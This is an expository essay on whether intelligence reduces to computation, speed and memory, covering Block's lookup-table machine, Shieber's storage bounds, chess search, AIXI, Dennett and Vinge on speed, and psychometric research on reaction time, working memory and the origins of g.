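In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) argued against the view that anything that behaves intelligently is intelligent by describing a machine that does everything by memory. He targeted a version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

If the test lasts an hour, a person can type only so many characters, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagined a team of programmers who list them all, delete those in which the second speaker doesn't make sense, and record the rest. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences and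 types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is up.

The programmers could make the replies consistent by imitating a particular person. In a later version, *The mind as the software of the brain* (Block, 1995) has them imitate an aunt whose nephew has brought her in to answer questions. If the judge asks her to explain general relativity, she tells him to ask her nephew, who is a professor. If the judge types gibberish, she says her nephew warned her about strange messages.

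Although this machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge might type, Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever remark. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we can't judge his own ability from them.

He added that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its recordings had arisen by cosmic accident, without any programmers, because it only matches text against a list. Block admitted that he couldn't say exactly what richer kind of processing is needed for intelligence, but he suggested that it might involve general principles of learning and problem-solving.

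Someone who judges intelligence only by results, as Legg and Hutter do, can reply that a machine that handles every conversation is intelligent, however it works. But the machine fails once the hour is over. In his 1995 paper, Block contrasted it with a person, who could perhaps continue indefinitely if given unlimited memory and motivation. The person could fill blank storage with new memories, but the machine would gain nothing from it until somebody added more replies, so the benefit would come from those replies rather than from the storage itself.

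### How large would the list be?

The list would be impossibly long even for a short conversation. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a passage of 100 words has 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible sequences. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Most of the sequences are nonsense, but even if only one in 10^100 made sense, 10^300 would remain.

Block considered a similar objection. He started from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, arbitrarily supposed that 10^15 of them were meaningful, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's test. That gives 10^1500 conversations. He also described a smaller machine that stores a branching tree with only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half of the sentences, the tree still has about 10^750 branches.

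The machine's size didn't trouble Block, because he needed only a logically possible machine to refute the definition of "intelligent" as "able to converse sensibly". Under that definition, an unintelligent machine that converses sensibly would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepted the logical point but asked what the test could reveal about machines that might really exist. He first considered how far a judge can generalize from a sample. Suppose a machine replies sensibly in 75 of 100 conversations chosen at random from all possible ones. If the machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, he calculated, the chance of a result that good is at most about 1 in 500. With 1,000 conversations and the same success rate, it is about 1 in 10^27.

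Shieber next asked how long a conversation a stored list could cover. In a shorter version of the argument, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, Shieber (2006) took an estimate that the universe can hold 10^120 bits and generously rounded it up to 10^200. English text carries about one bit of information per character, because earlier letters make later ones fairly predictable. A text of 670 characters, which is about 140 words or less than a minute of speech, therefore has roughly 2^670 likely versions, more than the 10^200 bits available to store them.

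This method gives a smaller count than the vocabulary calculation because it ignores unlikely sequences. At five bits per word, 100 words have about 10^150 likely versions instead of 10^400. But extra storage still helps very little. Making the store a thousand times larger adds about ten bits, which is enough for two more words. Storing replies to only half of the conversations reduces the requirement by one bit.

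In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) repeated the calculation for stores of different sizes, usually assuming that each Planck volume, an extremely small unit from physics, holds one bit.

| Store | Longest conversation it could cover |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe, ignoring the time signals take | 36.6 seconds |
| The same, if the universe were ten times older and larger | 37.2 seconds |
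| Small enough for a signal to cross its radius during the conversation | About 27 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a more realistic terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

A real machine that can talk sensibly about anything for several minutes must therefore generate its replies from something far smaller than a list of conversations. It has compressed the task, much as the program that adds by carrying does. Language models memorize some of their training text, but by the same arithmetic, stored conversations can't account for sensible replies across the whole range of new conversations.

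Compression isn't the same as intelligence, though. Shieber claimed only that Block's argument fails, and left open whether a different one might succeed. Block had suggested a hybrid machine with a modest number of stored replies and a few tricks, such as those used by ELIZA, a simple program that imitates a psychiatrist. ELIZA picks out key words like "father" to form its replies. In a 1991 public contest, five of ten judges took a variant of ELIZA for a person. Block, who was a referee, reported that most of the judges knew little about computers and didn't know how to ask a tricky question.

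Shieber's calculation assumes that the judge's questions are a fair sample of everything a judge could ask. People tend to ask predictable things, so a short, friendly chat is weak evidence of intelligence, much weaker than a long conversation with someone who keeps asking strange questions.

### What does a faster chess computer gain?

Calculation can replace a list of stored replies. Block imagined a computer that simulates a person by calculating the path of every elementary particle in their body. If it could do this for an hour, it could continue for a decade with the same equipment. He thought such a machine was arguably unintelligent, though he admitted that his case was incomplete. Shieber reports that Block later thought his similar remarks about simulating a person's psychology went too far.

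Whichever view is right, the computer in this example relies on more than speed. It starts with a complete physical description of a particular person, including how that person's brain is wired. Its speed only lets it compute how the described state changes over time, and it would simulate a rock if it started with a description of one.

Chess is a fairer test of what speed can do, because a program can start with little more than the rules. Suppose every position has 35 legal moves, which is close to the usual estimate. Looking ahead one half-move (a single move by one player) produces 35 positions. Two half-moves produce 1,225, and eight produce about 2.25 trillion.

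A chess computer made 1,000 times faster can examine 1,000 times as many positions in the same time. Each additional half-move multiplies the work by 35, so the computer can search log(1,000) ÷ log(35), or about 1.9, half-moves deeper. That is roughly one more move by each player.

A better search method can add much more. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now checking another. If the opponent could answer the second move by capturing the program's queen for nothing, the program can reject that move without checking the opponent's other 34 answers, because one good answer is enough to refute it. Programmers call this method alpha-beta pruning. It never changes the move the program chooses, because it skips only positions that could not affect the choice.

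In the best case, the program has to consider all 35 moves at only about every other level, so the work grows 35-fold with every two half-moves instead of every one. A search of eight half-moves then examines about 3 million positions instead of 2.25 trillion. At that depth, pruning speeds up the search as much as a computer 750,000 times faster would, and the advantage increases with depth.

| Increase in speed | Extra half-moves with exhaustive search | Extra half-moves with the best possible pruning |
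|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 times | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 million times | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 1 billion times | 5.8 | 11.7 |

Real programs don't reach the best case because it requires examining the strongest moves first, and a program that could always identify those wouldn't need to search. But programs can estimate which moves are strongest, and the better their estimates, the more of the search they can skip. Chess programs also have to evaluate who is ahead in the positions where they stop searching, and a deep search can't fully make up for poor evaluation.

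Speed can still replace a lot of skill. In American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019), the computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis call speed the major reason IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. They estimate that a computer can search billions of moves in the time a person takes to search perhaps hundreds. By that estimate, Deep Blue searched millions of times more moves than Kasparov but won the match only narrowly, so he must have had a much better way of choosing which moves to consider.

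Unlimited speed would make such skill unnecessary. A short program could follow every line of play to the end of the game and work backwards to find the best move. It would play perfect chess knowing only the rules. Nobody will ever run this program, because a game of 40 moves by each player would require examining about 10^123 positions.

### AIXI: intelligence from unlimited computation

Marcus Hutter extended this idea from chess to almost any task. In 2000 he proposed AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that starts without knowing the rules of its environment and has unlimited computation. It is the best argument that computation can be enough, because a single formula gives the whole method:

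aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

At each step, the agent takes an action, a, and receives an observation, o, and a reward, r. The current step is k and the last one is m. The braces show what each operation ranges over, and "arg max" means the action that gives the highest total. Each q is a program that might be generating the agent's environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The last sum includes every program that would output exactly those observations and rewards, given the agent's actions from the first step to the last.

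The formula combines learning with planning. AIXI learns by considering every program that could model its environment, discarding those that contradict what it has observed, and giving shorter programs more weight. Like a chess program, it plans by searching ahead and picking its own best action at each future step. But it averages over what the environment might do, whereas a chess program assumes the opponent's best reply.

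For example, suppose one step remains and only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen. One is 10 bits long and predicts a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The other is 13 bits long and predicts the opposite. The shorter program gets eight times as much weight, so AIXI goes left, where the expected reward is 8/9, compared with 1/9 for going right. If more steps remained and going left brought no reward, AIXI would discard the shorter program and go right next time.

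AIXI performs optimally on average across all the environments a computer could generate, if simpler environments count for more. Legg and Hutter use this same weighted average to measure intelligence, so AIXI gets the highest possible score more or less by construction. If their definition is right, a general learning method, experience to learn from and unlimited computation are enough for intelligence, and the method can be very short.

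However, no computer can run AIXI. To apply the formula, a computer would have to know which programs produce a given set of observations. Some programs run forever without producing anything more, and Turing proved that no general procedure can identify them all. A faster computer would have the same problem, so "unlimited" here means more than any finite speed.

Hutter also described a bounded version, AIXItl, that a computer could run in principle. It considers only decision-making programs of at most l bits and gives each one at most t units of time per step. It uses only programs proved not to overestimate their expected reward, and follows the one with the highest estimate. Roughly, AIXItl does at least as well as any other agent within the same limits whose performance can be proved in this way.

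Each step takes time proportional to t × 2^l, on top of an initial search for proofs. A computer that had been checking 10^18 candidate programs per second since the Big Bang would by now have checked all the programs of up to about 118 bits, or 15 characters of text. A computer 1,000 times faster would add ten bits, little more than one character. Useful programs are usually at least thousands of characters long.

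Researchers have built practical approximations. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues published one that learned simple games, including a small version of Pac-Man. It used a restricted family of predictions that a computer can combine efficiently, instead of every program, and it planned by sampling possible futures. These shortcuts made it usable but meant it no longer applied to every environment.

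Even with unlimited speed, AIXI needs someone to choose a sensible programming language first, because the probabilities it starts with depend on the lengths of programs, which vary by language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that with a sufficiently bad choice of language, AIXI can start with such a high probability that exploring leads to disaster that it never explores.

AIXI therefore supports the capacity claim only in an idealized form. With unlimited computation, a very simple method would be enough. But real computers are limited, and a method that ignores this fails on nearly everything, so most of the difficulty is in finding algorithms that need far less computation.

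### A mind too slow for its world

Hutter's formula also assumes that the environment waits while the agent decides. That holds in chess, within the limits of the clock, but not in traffic. For this reason, Dennett wrote that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to respond is not intelligent in practice, however complex its brain is.

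He made the point in a reply to the philosopher John Searle, who had argued in 1980 that running a program could never be enough to give a computer a mind. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with rules for which Chinese symbols to send out in response to those he received. People outside would think that someone in the room understood Chinese, but Searle would not understand a word. He concluded that a computer following the same rules would not understand anything either.

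Dennett thought that the right program could produce a mind if it ran fast enough to control a body. He asked readers to compare two machines that run the same program, one a million times slower. The slow one might consist of beer cans tied with string. Only the fast one can guide a body through the world. If it takes one second to decide to step out of the road, the slow one takes more than eleven days.

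He said that great speed doesn't produce "some mysterious emergent effect". Speed matters only relative to the surroundings. If everything important happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing.

How much speed is necessary therefore depends on the task. A mathematician who takes a year over a proof may still be brilliant, but a driver who takes a minute to notice a red light can't drive safely. Legg and Hutter's formula assumes that the system and its environment take turns, as in chess, and it gives Dennett's two machines the same score. It is therefore a poor guide to how well a system would cope in a world that keeps changing while the system computes, unless the description of the environment includes the delays.

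Dennett also suspected that only a living brain would be fast enough. He cited an estimate of 10^15 operations per second for the brain, about 100,000 times faster than the best parallel computers of the time. He said the true figure might be far higher if molecules inside each nerve cell also computed, though he called this unlikely. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás had told him that cells couldn't pass on the results quickly enough for it to help. The fastest supercomputers now exceed 10^18 operations per second, so brains no longer have an advantage in raw speed if the 10^15 estimate is right. But nobody has settled how much of a cell's chemistry a simulation would need to include.

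Searle held that even a machine fast enough to match a person's behaviour in real time might have no mind. Dennett replied that Searle's real subject was consciousness. If Dennett is right, Searle's argument leaves open whether a fast enough program could be intelligent.

### A dog's mind at high speed

In a 1993 essay on superhuman intelligence, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. At 1,000 times normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in one year.

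Vinge expected readers to answer no, and universality suggests why. A faster computer running the same program goes through the same steps sooner. If the dog's brain had no way of representing prime numbers, the dog still wouldn't think of them in a thousand years. A dog also can't follow a rulebook, whereas Searle in his room can follow one for a language he doesn't know. With enough paper and patience, he could carry out any program, including one that does things he could never have thought of.

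Nobody has run the experiment, and a dog isn't entirely a fixed program, because dogs learn. A dog with a thousand years of experience would surely know more than any living dog, at least until its memory was full. But dogs do not seem to get closer to arithmetic as they age, so more years of the same kind of learning might not help. Vinge allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up, but that would change the algorithm as well as the speed.

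Vinge's and Dennett's claims are compatible. Dennett argued that a mind that has to act in a changing world needs speed, while Vinge denied that speed is sufficient. A human-level mind running a million times too slowly could not cross a road safely, even though its program was suitable. The fast dog could easily avoid the traffic but would still be unable to read the road signs.

AIXI is harder to reconcile with the dog example, because it seems to show that enough computation can produce any insight. AIXI's program can always use extra steps to test another explanation or look further ahead, but many programs have no use for them. For example, once a computer has found a name in a list, more time doesn't improve the answer. A dog's mind may gain from extra time only up to a point, and trained AI models also differ in how much they gain from longer reasoning.

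## Do quicker thinking and larger working memory explain why some people reason better?

Vinge's fast dog runs the same program as any other dog, but faster. Psychologists have asked whether people who reason well differ from others in the same way. If everyone does a very simple mental task by the same procedure, those who finish sooner must have faster "processors", which should help them with every other mental task too. *Binet's Error*, an article on the origins of g, describes this computer analogy and says serious research on it began in the 1970s. The main rival theory attributes g to how well people control their own thinking. Psychologists often study that control through working memory, so the two theories correspond roughly to the speed and storage in the capacity claim.

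Most of the research concerns fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on acquired knowledge. A typical test shows a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing. The person works out the grid's rules and picks the missing figure from a set of options. Scores on these matrix tests correlate strongly with g.

### Timing simple decisions

Reaction-time tasks are so easy that nearly everyone gets them right and people differ mainly in how long they take. In *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, Der and Deary (2017) used a device with a screen and five buttons. In the simple task, people pressed one button as soon as a zero appeared. In the four-choice task, they rested two fingers of each hand on four buttons and pressed the one that matched the digit on the screen. Thirty-year-olds took an average of 0.29 seconds in the simple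 task and 0.54 in the four-choice task.

Reaction times include the time it takes to move a finger, but inspection times don't. In an inspection-time task, a screen flashes two lines, one clearly longer than the other, and then covers them with a pattern. The person says which line was longer and can take as long as they like to answer. Their inspection time is the shortest flash at which they are nearly always right, often less than a tenth of a second. Grudnik and Kranzler combined the earlier studies in 2001 and found an average correlation of about −0.3 between inspection time and intelligence. The correlation strengthened to about −0.5 when they corrected for measurement error and for samples with a narrow range of ability.

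These correlations are negative because shorter times go with higher scores. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance (the standard measure of how much test scores differ) that the times predict. A correlation of −0.5 corresponds to 25%, and one of −0.3 to only 9%.

Deary, Der and Ford (2001), in *Reaction times and intelligence differences*, measured the reaction times and general intelligence test scores of 900 people aged about 56 in the west of Scotland to find out how strongly the two are linked in the general population. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants.

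| Task | Source | Correlation with intelligence | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reaction time | Sheppard and Vernon | −0.22 | 5% |
| Simple reaction time | Deary and colleagues | −0.31 | 10% |
| Eight-choice reaction time | Sheppard and Vernon | −0.40 | 16% |
| Four-choice reaction time | Deary and colleagues | −0.49 | 24% |

"Explained" has only a statistical meaning here. Suppose someone picks two people at random and bets that the one with faster reactions has the higher test score. If the scores follow the usual bell-curve pattern, the bet is right about 66% of the time when the correlation is −0.49 and about 57% of the time when it is −0.22. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

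Part of the gap between the review and the Scottish study probably comes from who took part. Psychologists often test university students, who differ less in ability than the general population. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, uses these figures to warn that narrow samples make correlations look too weak. Der and Deary later tested 2,196 people in three age groups and found correlations between intelligence and four-choice reaction time of −0.44 at age 30, −0.47 at 50 and −0.53 at 69.

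Time limits can make the link between speed and reasoning look stronger than it is. The Scottish test had 65 questions and lasted ten minutes, so a quick person could attempt more of them. In *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023) examined this in 200 people who took a timed reasoning test and a reaction-time task with one, two or four possible positions. Reaction time and reasoning correlated at −0.42, and the correlation fell only slightly when they statistically removed the effect of running out of time. They then split reaction time into a basic part that was the same at every level and a part that grew with the number of choices. After the correction, only the part that grew with the choices still correlated with reasoning, while the basic part correlated with how far people got before time ran out.

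Of the kinds of mental speed, how fast someone reacts to a signal they expect tells us the least about how well they reason. When researchers sort each person's reaction times from fastest to slowest, the slowest times usually correlate most strongly with intelligence. *Do Attentional Lapses Account for the Worst Performance Rule* cites a meta-analysis of 23 datasets that supports this pattern, although a few studies did not find it. The pattern is hard to explain if people differ only in processing speed, and one possible reason for it is lapses of attention.

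### Which mental steps are faster?

Researchers can use electrodes on the scalp to time some of the steps between seeing a signal and pressing a button. *An Investigation of the Slope Parameters of Reaction Times and P3 Latencies* explains the method. A person repeats a task many times, and the researchers average the recordings so that brain activity unrelated to the task largely cancels out. This leaves a series of waves. The early waves reflect perception, and later ones, such as the P3 (the third positive wave), reflect steps like evaluating the signal and updating memory.

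Anna-Lena Schubert, Dirk Hagemann and Gidon Frischkorn recorded these waves in 122 people for a 2017 paper, *Is general intelligence little more than the speed of higher-order processing?* They estimated that the speed of the later steps accounted for about 80% of the variance in g, more than three times as much as four-choice reaction times did in Scotland.

The 80% describes a relation between two latent variables, not any single wave. A latent variable is a statistical estimate of what several measures have in common, with the error and peculiarities of each measure removed. Such estimates are uncertain with 122 people. The result also doesn't support the idea that more intelligent people have generally faster brains, because the advantage was specific to later processing. *Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed on the Association between Age Differences* describes the same pattern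 in other studies of fluid intelligence. One person might also evaluate a signal or update memory by a better procedure than another, in which case the algorithm would differ as well as the speed.

If faster processing makes people more intelligent, speeding it up should raise their test scores. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Faster, but not smarter*, a double-blind study of nicotine given through the skin. Nicotine shortened reaction times and made the P3 come earlier, but they found no effect on intelligence scores. They suggested that some structural feature of the brain makes people both faster and more intelligent, so speed and intelligence are correlated without one causing the other.

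The experiment is weaker evidence than its title suggests. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.078 for the test scores in *Faster equals smarter*, a conference abstract on the same work. If nicotine had no effect on the scores, a result at least that far from zero would occur about 8% of the time, so the finding is inconclusive. An experiment with a few dozen people could also easily miss a small benefit. Suppose the drug made people faster by 0.3 standard deviations, and speed and intelligence had a correlation of 0.5 entirely because speed affects intelligence. Scores would then rise by 0.15 standard deviations, or about two IQ points. The study counts against a large, immediate effect of speed on intelligence, but not against a small effect or one that builds up over years of learning.

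### Taking in information and taking time

Reaction times also depend on how cautious people are. Suppose two people take in evidence at the same rate, ten units per second. One answers after collecting five units, in half a second, and the other after eight units, in 0.8 seconds. The second person takes longer only because they are more careful, and they make fewer mistakes. Psychologists separate speed from caution with a formula called the drift-diffusion model. They use it to estimate, from the full spread of a person's response times and their errors, how fast the person takes in information, how much evidence they require, and how long they need for things like moving a finger.

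In *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information* (2024), Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues used this model to compare the two theories of g. They gave 148 people nine tasks that are supposed to require mental control, such as reporting which way an arrow points when the arrows around it point the other way. The same people also did three simpler tasks that need very little control. People who took in information quickly in one control task tended to do so in the others, but their speed in the simple tasks fully accounted for this tendency. Löffler and colleagues therefore found no sign of a separate general ability to control one's thinking.

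The result favored speed over control, but the support was limited. The model fitted the data only moderately well, and speed of information uptake correlated at 0.46 with intelligence, which is about 21% of the variance. Speed also correlated at 0.46 with working memory capacity. If speed alone connected working memory with intelligence, those two should correlate at about 0.46 × 0.46, or 0.21. Their correlation in an earlier version of the model was 0.76, so most of the connection must come from something else.

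On hard problems, good reasoners are often slower. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, analysed the results of 1,176 people who had taken a 24-problem matrix test with no time limit. People with higher intelligence scores took longer on average to reach correct answers. When each problem was analysed separately, they were faster on the first eight but slower on the other sixteen. The separate analysis was needed because the problems became harder and the test ended after five wrong answers in a row, so only the better reasoners reached the slowest problems, which could have raised their average time.

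To explain this, they built computer models of the brains of 650 participants, fitted each model to that person's scans, and connected it to a small simulated decision circuit. The circuit decided quickly and made more mistakes when activity in different regions was less synchronized, and gathered evidence for longer when it was more synchronized. The mechanism is plausible, but the real data support it only weakly. Average synchrony between brain regions correlated at just 0.13 with the time people took, which accounts for under 2% of the variance, and did not correlate significantly with g. The stronger correlations in the study come from group averages, which hide most of the differences between individuals.

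Experiments confirm that hard reasoning needs time. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded*, Gonthier (2023) gave people matrix problems with and without time pressure. Even a generous limit made them hurry more than they needed to, starting with the first problem, and their accuracy fell by about a third of a standard deviation. Gonthier also found that the most able people cut their time the most, because they normally spend extra time on difficult problems and so have more to cut.

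This is consistent with the finding that higher scorers are quicker at simple tasks, because the time a person spends on a problem depends on both the number of steps and the speed of each one. Someone who takes 20% less time on each step but carries out twice as many steps will need 60% longer. The extra steps might go into checking an answer or trying another rule. Quick steps may still help good reasoners, but the time they spend on a hard problem depends mostly on how much thinking they choose to do.

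### How closely does reasoning follow working memory?

Working memory tasks make people hold information in mind while doing other mental work, such as remembering a growing list of letters while checking whether sums are correct. In 1990, the psychologists Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal compared six working memory tasks with fifteen reasoning tests in four large samples. They estimated each ability from what its tests had in common. The two abilities correlated at 0.80 to 0.90, which means they shared 64% to 81% of their variance. Kyllonen and Christal suggested in their paper's title that reasoning ability was little more than working memory capacity.

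Some of that agreement may reflect skill with arithmetic, which would have helped people on some of the reasoning and memory tests. In *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023) point out that one of the reasoning tests consisted of arithmetic word problems and that some of the memory tasks also used arithmetic.

Three groups of psychologists argued in 2005 over how strong the link is. Phillip Ackerman and his colleagues averaged the results of 86 samples and got a correlation of 0.48, which they considered far too low for the two abilities to be the same. Michael Kane and his colleagues replied that the relevant studies were those that estimated latent variables from several tests of each ability. They found 14 suitable datasets, which gave a correlation of 0.72. Klaus Oberauer and his colleagues reanalysed the data, correcting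 what they saw as flaws in the method, and got 0.85.

The three figures correspond to 23%, 52% and 72% of the variance, so the result depends heavily on the method. The higher estimates are better evidence about the underlying abilities, because any one memory task also measures skills specific to that task, which lowers the correlation. Even a correlation of 0.85 leaves more than a quarter of the variance unexplained, but on all three estimates working memory predicts reasoning better than simple reaction times do.

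Storage alone doesn't seem to explain why working memory predicts reasoning. Repeating a string of digits in order mainly requires holding them, while repeating them backwards also requires rearranging them. In the research that Hagemann and colleagues review, backward recall is almost twice as closely tied to intelligence as forward recall. Another study in their review found that simple short-term memory added nothing to the prediction of fluid intelligence once researchers accounted for working memory. This is a problem for the claim that greater storage capacity explains better reasoning, since a larger store should then help even if a person does nothing with its contents.

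### What happens when researchers change working memory?

To test for a causal effect, Hagemann and colleagues gave 60 students 18 matrix problems and randomly assigned each student to one of four conditions. Everyone heard a metronome tick once a second. One group ignored it, another repeatedly counted from one to four, and a third tapped four keys in order. The fourth group had to say a random digit on every tick, which is surprisingly demanding because people have to keep track of what they have said and suppress familiar sequences such as "three, four, five".

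Only the students who said random digits solved fewer matrix problems, and the difference accounted for 15% of the variance in scores. Counting and tapping, which occupy the parts of working memory that hold sounds and positions, did not lower scores. When 60 other students did working memory tasks instead of matrix problems, the same distractions accounted for 40% of the variance. The researchers argued that if the two kinds of task measured the same ability, a distraction should disrupt both about equally.

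The experiment gives good evidence that reasoning depends on working memory. The 15% is the effect of one distraction in one experiment, not the share of natural differences between people that is due to working memory. A heavier distraction would have produced a larger figure. The comparison with 40% is more useful, though saying digits aloud may interfere especially with remembering letters and numbers, which two of the three memory tasks required. Both percentages are also rough, because each experiment had 60 students.

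Other researchers have tried to enlarge working memory through practice. In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and her colleagues had people train for about 25 minutes a day on a task called dual n-back. Trainees see a series of positions while hearing a series of letters, and have to notice when the current position or letter matches the one a certain number of steps earlier. The task becomes harder as they improve. After 8 to 19 days of training, they had gained more on an intelligence test than people who did no training, and those who trained for more days gained more.

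The result attracted a lot of attention but did not hold up well. Thomas Redick and his colleagues published a stricter test in 2013, in which one comparison group spent the same number of sessions practising a visual search task. Twenty sessions of n-back training made people much better at n-back, but their scores fell slightly on six of the eight tests of fluid intelligence, and they did no better overall than the comparison groups.

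A later meta-analysis of 87 training studies, which Hagemann and colleagues summarize, found the same pattern. Trainees improved more than groups that practised something else, by about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks much like those they had practised and by about 0.3 on other working memory tasks. Their average advantage on reasoning, reading and arithmetic was below 0.1.

This would show that working memory capacity doesn't matter for reasoning only if the training increased capacity, and it may instead have taught people better methods for a narrow set of tasks. The psychologists Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported an extreme case in 1980. With more than 200 hours of practice, a student went from repeating seven random digits to repeating 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to group the digits into running times. When the experimenters switched to letters, he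 could recall only about six. His storage capacity had apparently not changed, but he had found a much better way to encode digits.

Training studies therefore can't rule out that people with more capacity reason better because of it. They do show that people can greatly improve their score on a memory task without improving the general ability the task is supposed to measure.

### Why the correlations leave the cause open

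Speed and reasoning would be correlated if speed helped people reason, but also if better reasoning made people faster. A good reasoner may find a more efficient way to do even a simple task, and so finish it sooner.

A third factor, such as age, may influence both speed and intelligence. When Der and Deary combined their three age groups, the correlation between four-choice reaction time and intelligence was −0.58, stronger than in any single group. Older people were slower and had lower scores, so combining the ages strengthened the correlation without revealing more about how speed affects thinking. The researchers knew everyone's age and could correct for it. Effort is harder to correct for, and a participant who doesn't care about the results may do badly on every test. Sheppard and Vernon report that the link between speed and IQ comes largely from shared genetic influences, but the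 genes might affect speed, which then affects reasoning, or they might affect each separately.

Speed may also help reasoning by way of working memory. *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* describes a theory in which information fades unless a person keeps refreshing it, so someone who processes each item quickly has more time to refresh the rest. *Processing Speed is Related to the General Psychopathology Factor in Youth* (Kramer, Willcutt and colleagues, 2023) cites studies that fit this theory, in which children's gains in speed came before their gains in working memory and reasoning. It also cites an experiment in which changing people's processing speed affected their working memory performance. The order of the children's gains makes a causal role for speed more likely in children, but something else that matures early, such as attention, could produce the same sequence.

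### Is g itself emergent?

Speed and working memory are both attempts to find the thing that g measures. But tests could correlate even if no such thing exists.

Spearman, who discovered the correlations in 1904, believed that they had a single cause, a kind of mental energy that people draw on in every task. His theory predicts that if one test correlates 0.8 with g and another correlates 0.6 with it, and the tests have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other should be 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. Real test results fit this pattern fairly closely once researchers allow for groups of similar tests. In Spearman's view, g is not emergent, because it exists before the separate abilities draw on it.

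In 2006, Han van der Maas and his colleagues showed that the same pattern can arise with no common ingredient. In their mutualism model, a child's abilities begin separately and help one another grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an explanation of a puzzle, for instance, and better reasoning makes it easier to guess the meaning of a new word. They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where biologists use it for species that benefit one another:

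dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over every other ability j

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing, and aᵢ sets its general rate of growth. Kᵢ is the level it would reach on its own, which depends on a person's genes and surroundings. The first part of the equation describes growth that slows as the ability gets close to that level. The second part adds the help from other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps ability i.

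If two abilities help each other equally, they stop growing when x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁. Suppose M is 0.25, and each person's limits for vocabulary (K₁) and reasoning (K₂) are either 10 or 20. Four people are then enough to cover every combination of limits.

| Person | Vocabulary limit, K₁ | Reasoning limit, K₂ | Final vocabulary, x₁ | Final reasoning, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 10 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
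| Ben | 10 | 20 | 16 | 24 |
| Cara | 20 | 10 | 24 | 16 |
| Dev | 20 | 20 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

In the model, vocabulary limits and reasoning limits are uncorrelated, but the final abilities have a correlation of 0.47. Ben has the same vocabulary limit as Ann but ends up with a better vocabulary because his reasoning helped him learn words. If many abilities help one another like this, every pair of tests will correlate, and a psychologist who analyses the scores will find a g factor even though nothing in the model corresponds to it.

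If mutualism is correct, g is weakly emergent in the sense defined earlier, because it comes from interactions between abilities rather than from any single ability. (The two-ability case would not meet Bedau's requirement for simulation, since a little algebra predicts the outcome.) But the model doesn't specify which abilities are basic or how strongly each one helps the others, and a researcher who can choose those strengths freely can fit many different sets of results.

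Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed another explanation, process overlap theory, in 2016. In this theory, each test draws on many mental processes, and different tests share some of them. If two tests each depend equally on four independent processes and have two in common, their correlation will be 0.5. Kovacs and Conway argued that the processes most tests share are those that control attention and working memory. These processes also act as a bottleneck, since a person who loses track of a problem will fail it however good their vocabulary or spatial skill is. Kovacs and Conway regard g as a summary, much as socio-economic status summarizes income, education and occupation without causing any of them. They call g emergent, but they use the word more loosely than it is used in mutualism, where the parts interact, because in their theory the correlations come from tests sharing processes.

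All three theories can reproduce the correlations from a single round of testing, so researchers have to test other predictions.

| Theory | What produces g | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Single cause | One resource that every ability uses | Changing that resource changes all abilities together |
| Mutualism | Abilities that help one another grow | A child who is ahead in one ability later gains more in others |
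| Process overlap | Control processes that many tests share | Measures of control correlate with reasoning, and tests correlate more strongly among people with weak control |

Studies that follow the same people over time give mutualism some support. In a 2017 study, Rogier Kievit and his colleagues tested 785 people aged about 14 to 25 on two occasions. Those who started with a better vocabulary made larger gains in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning made larger gains in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model with a single general factor. In 2019, Kievit's group found a similar pattern in 227 children. Both studies were observational, so an unmeasured influence such as good schooling could have contributed to both kinds of gain.

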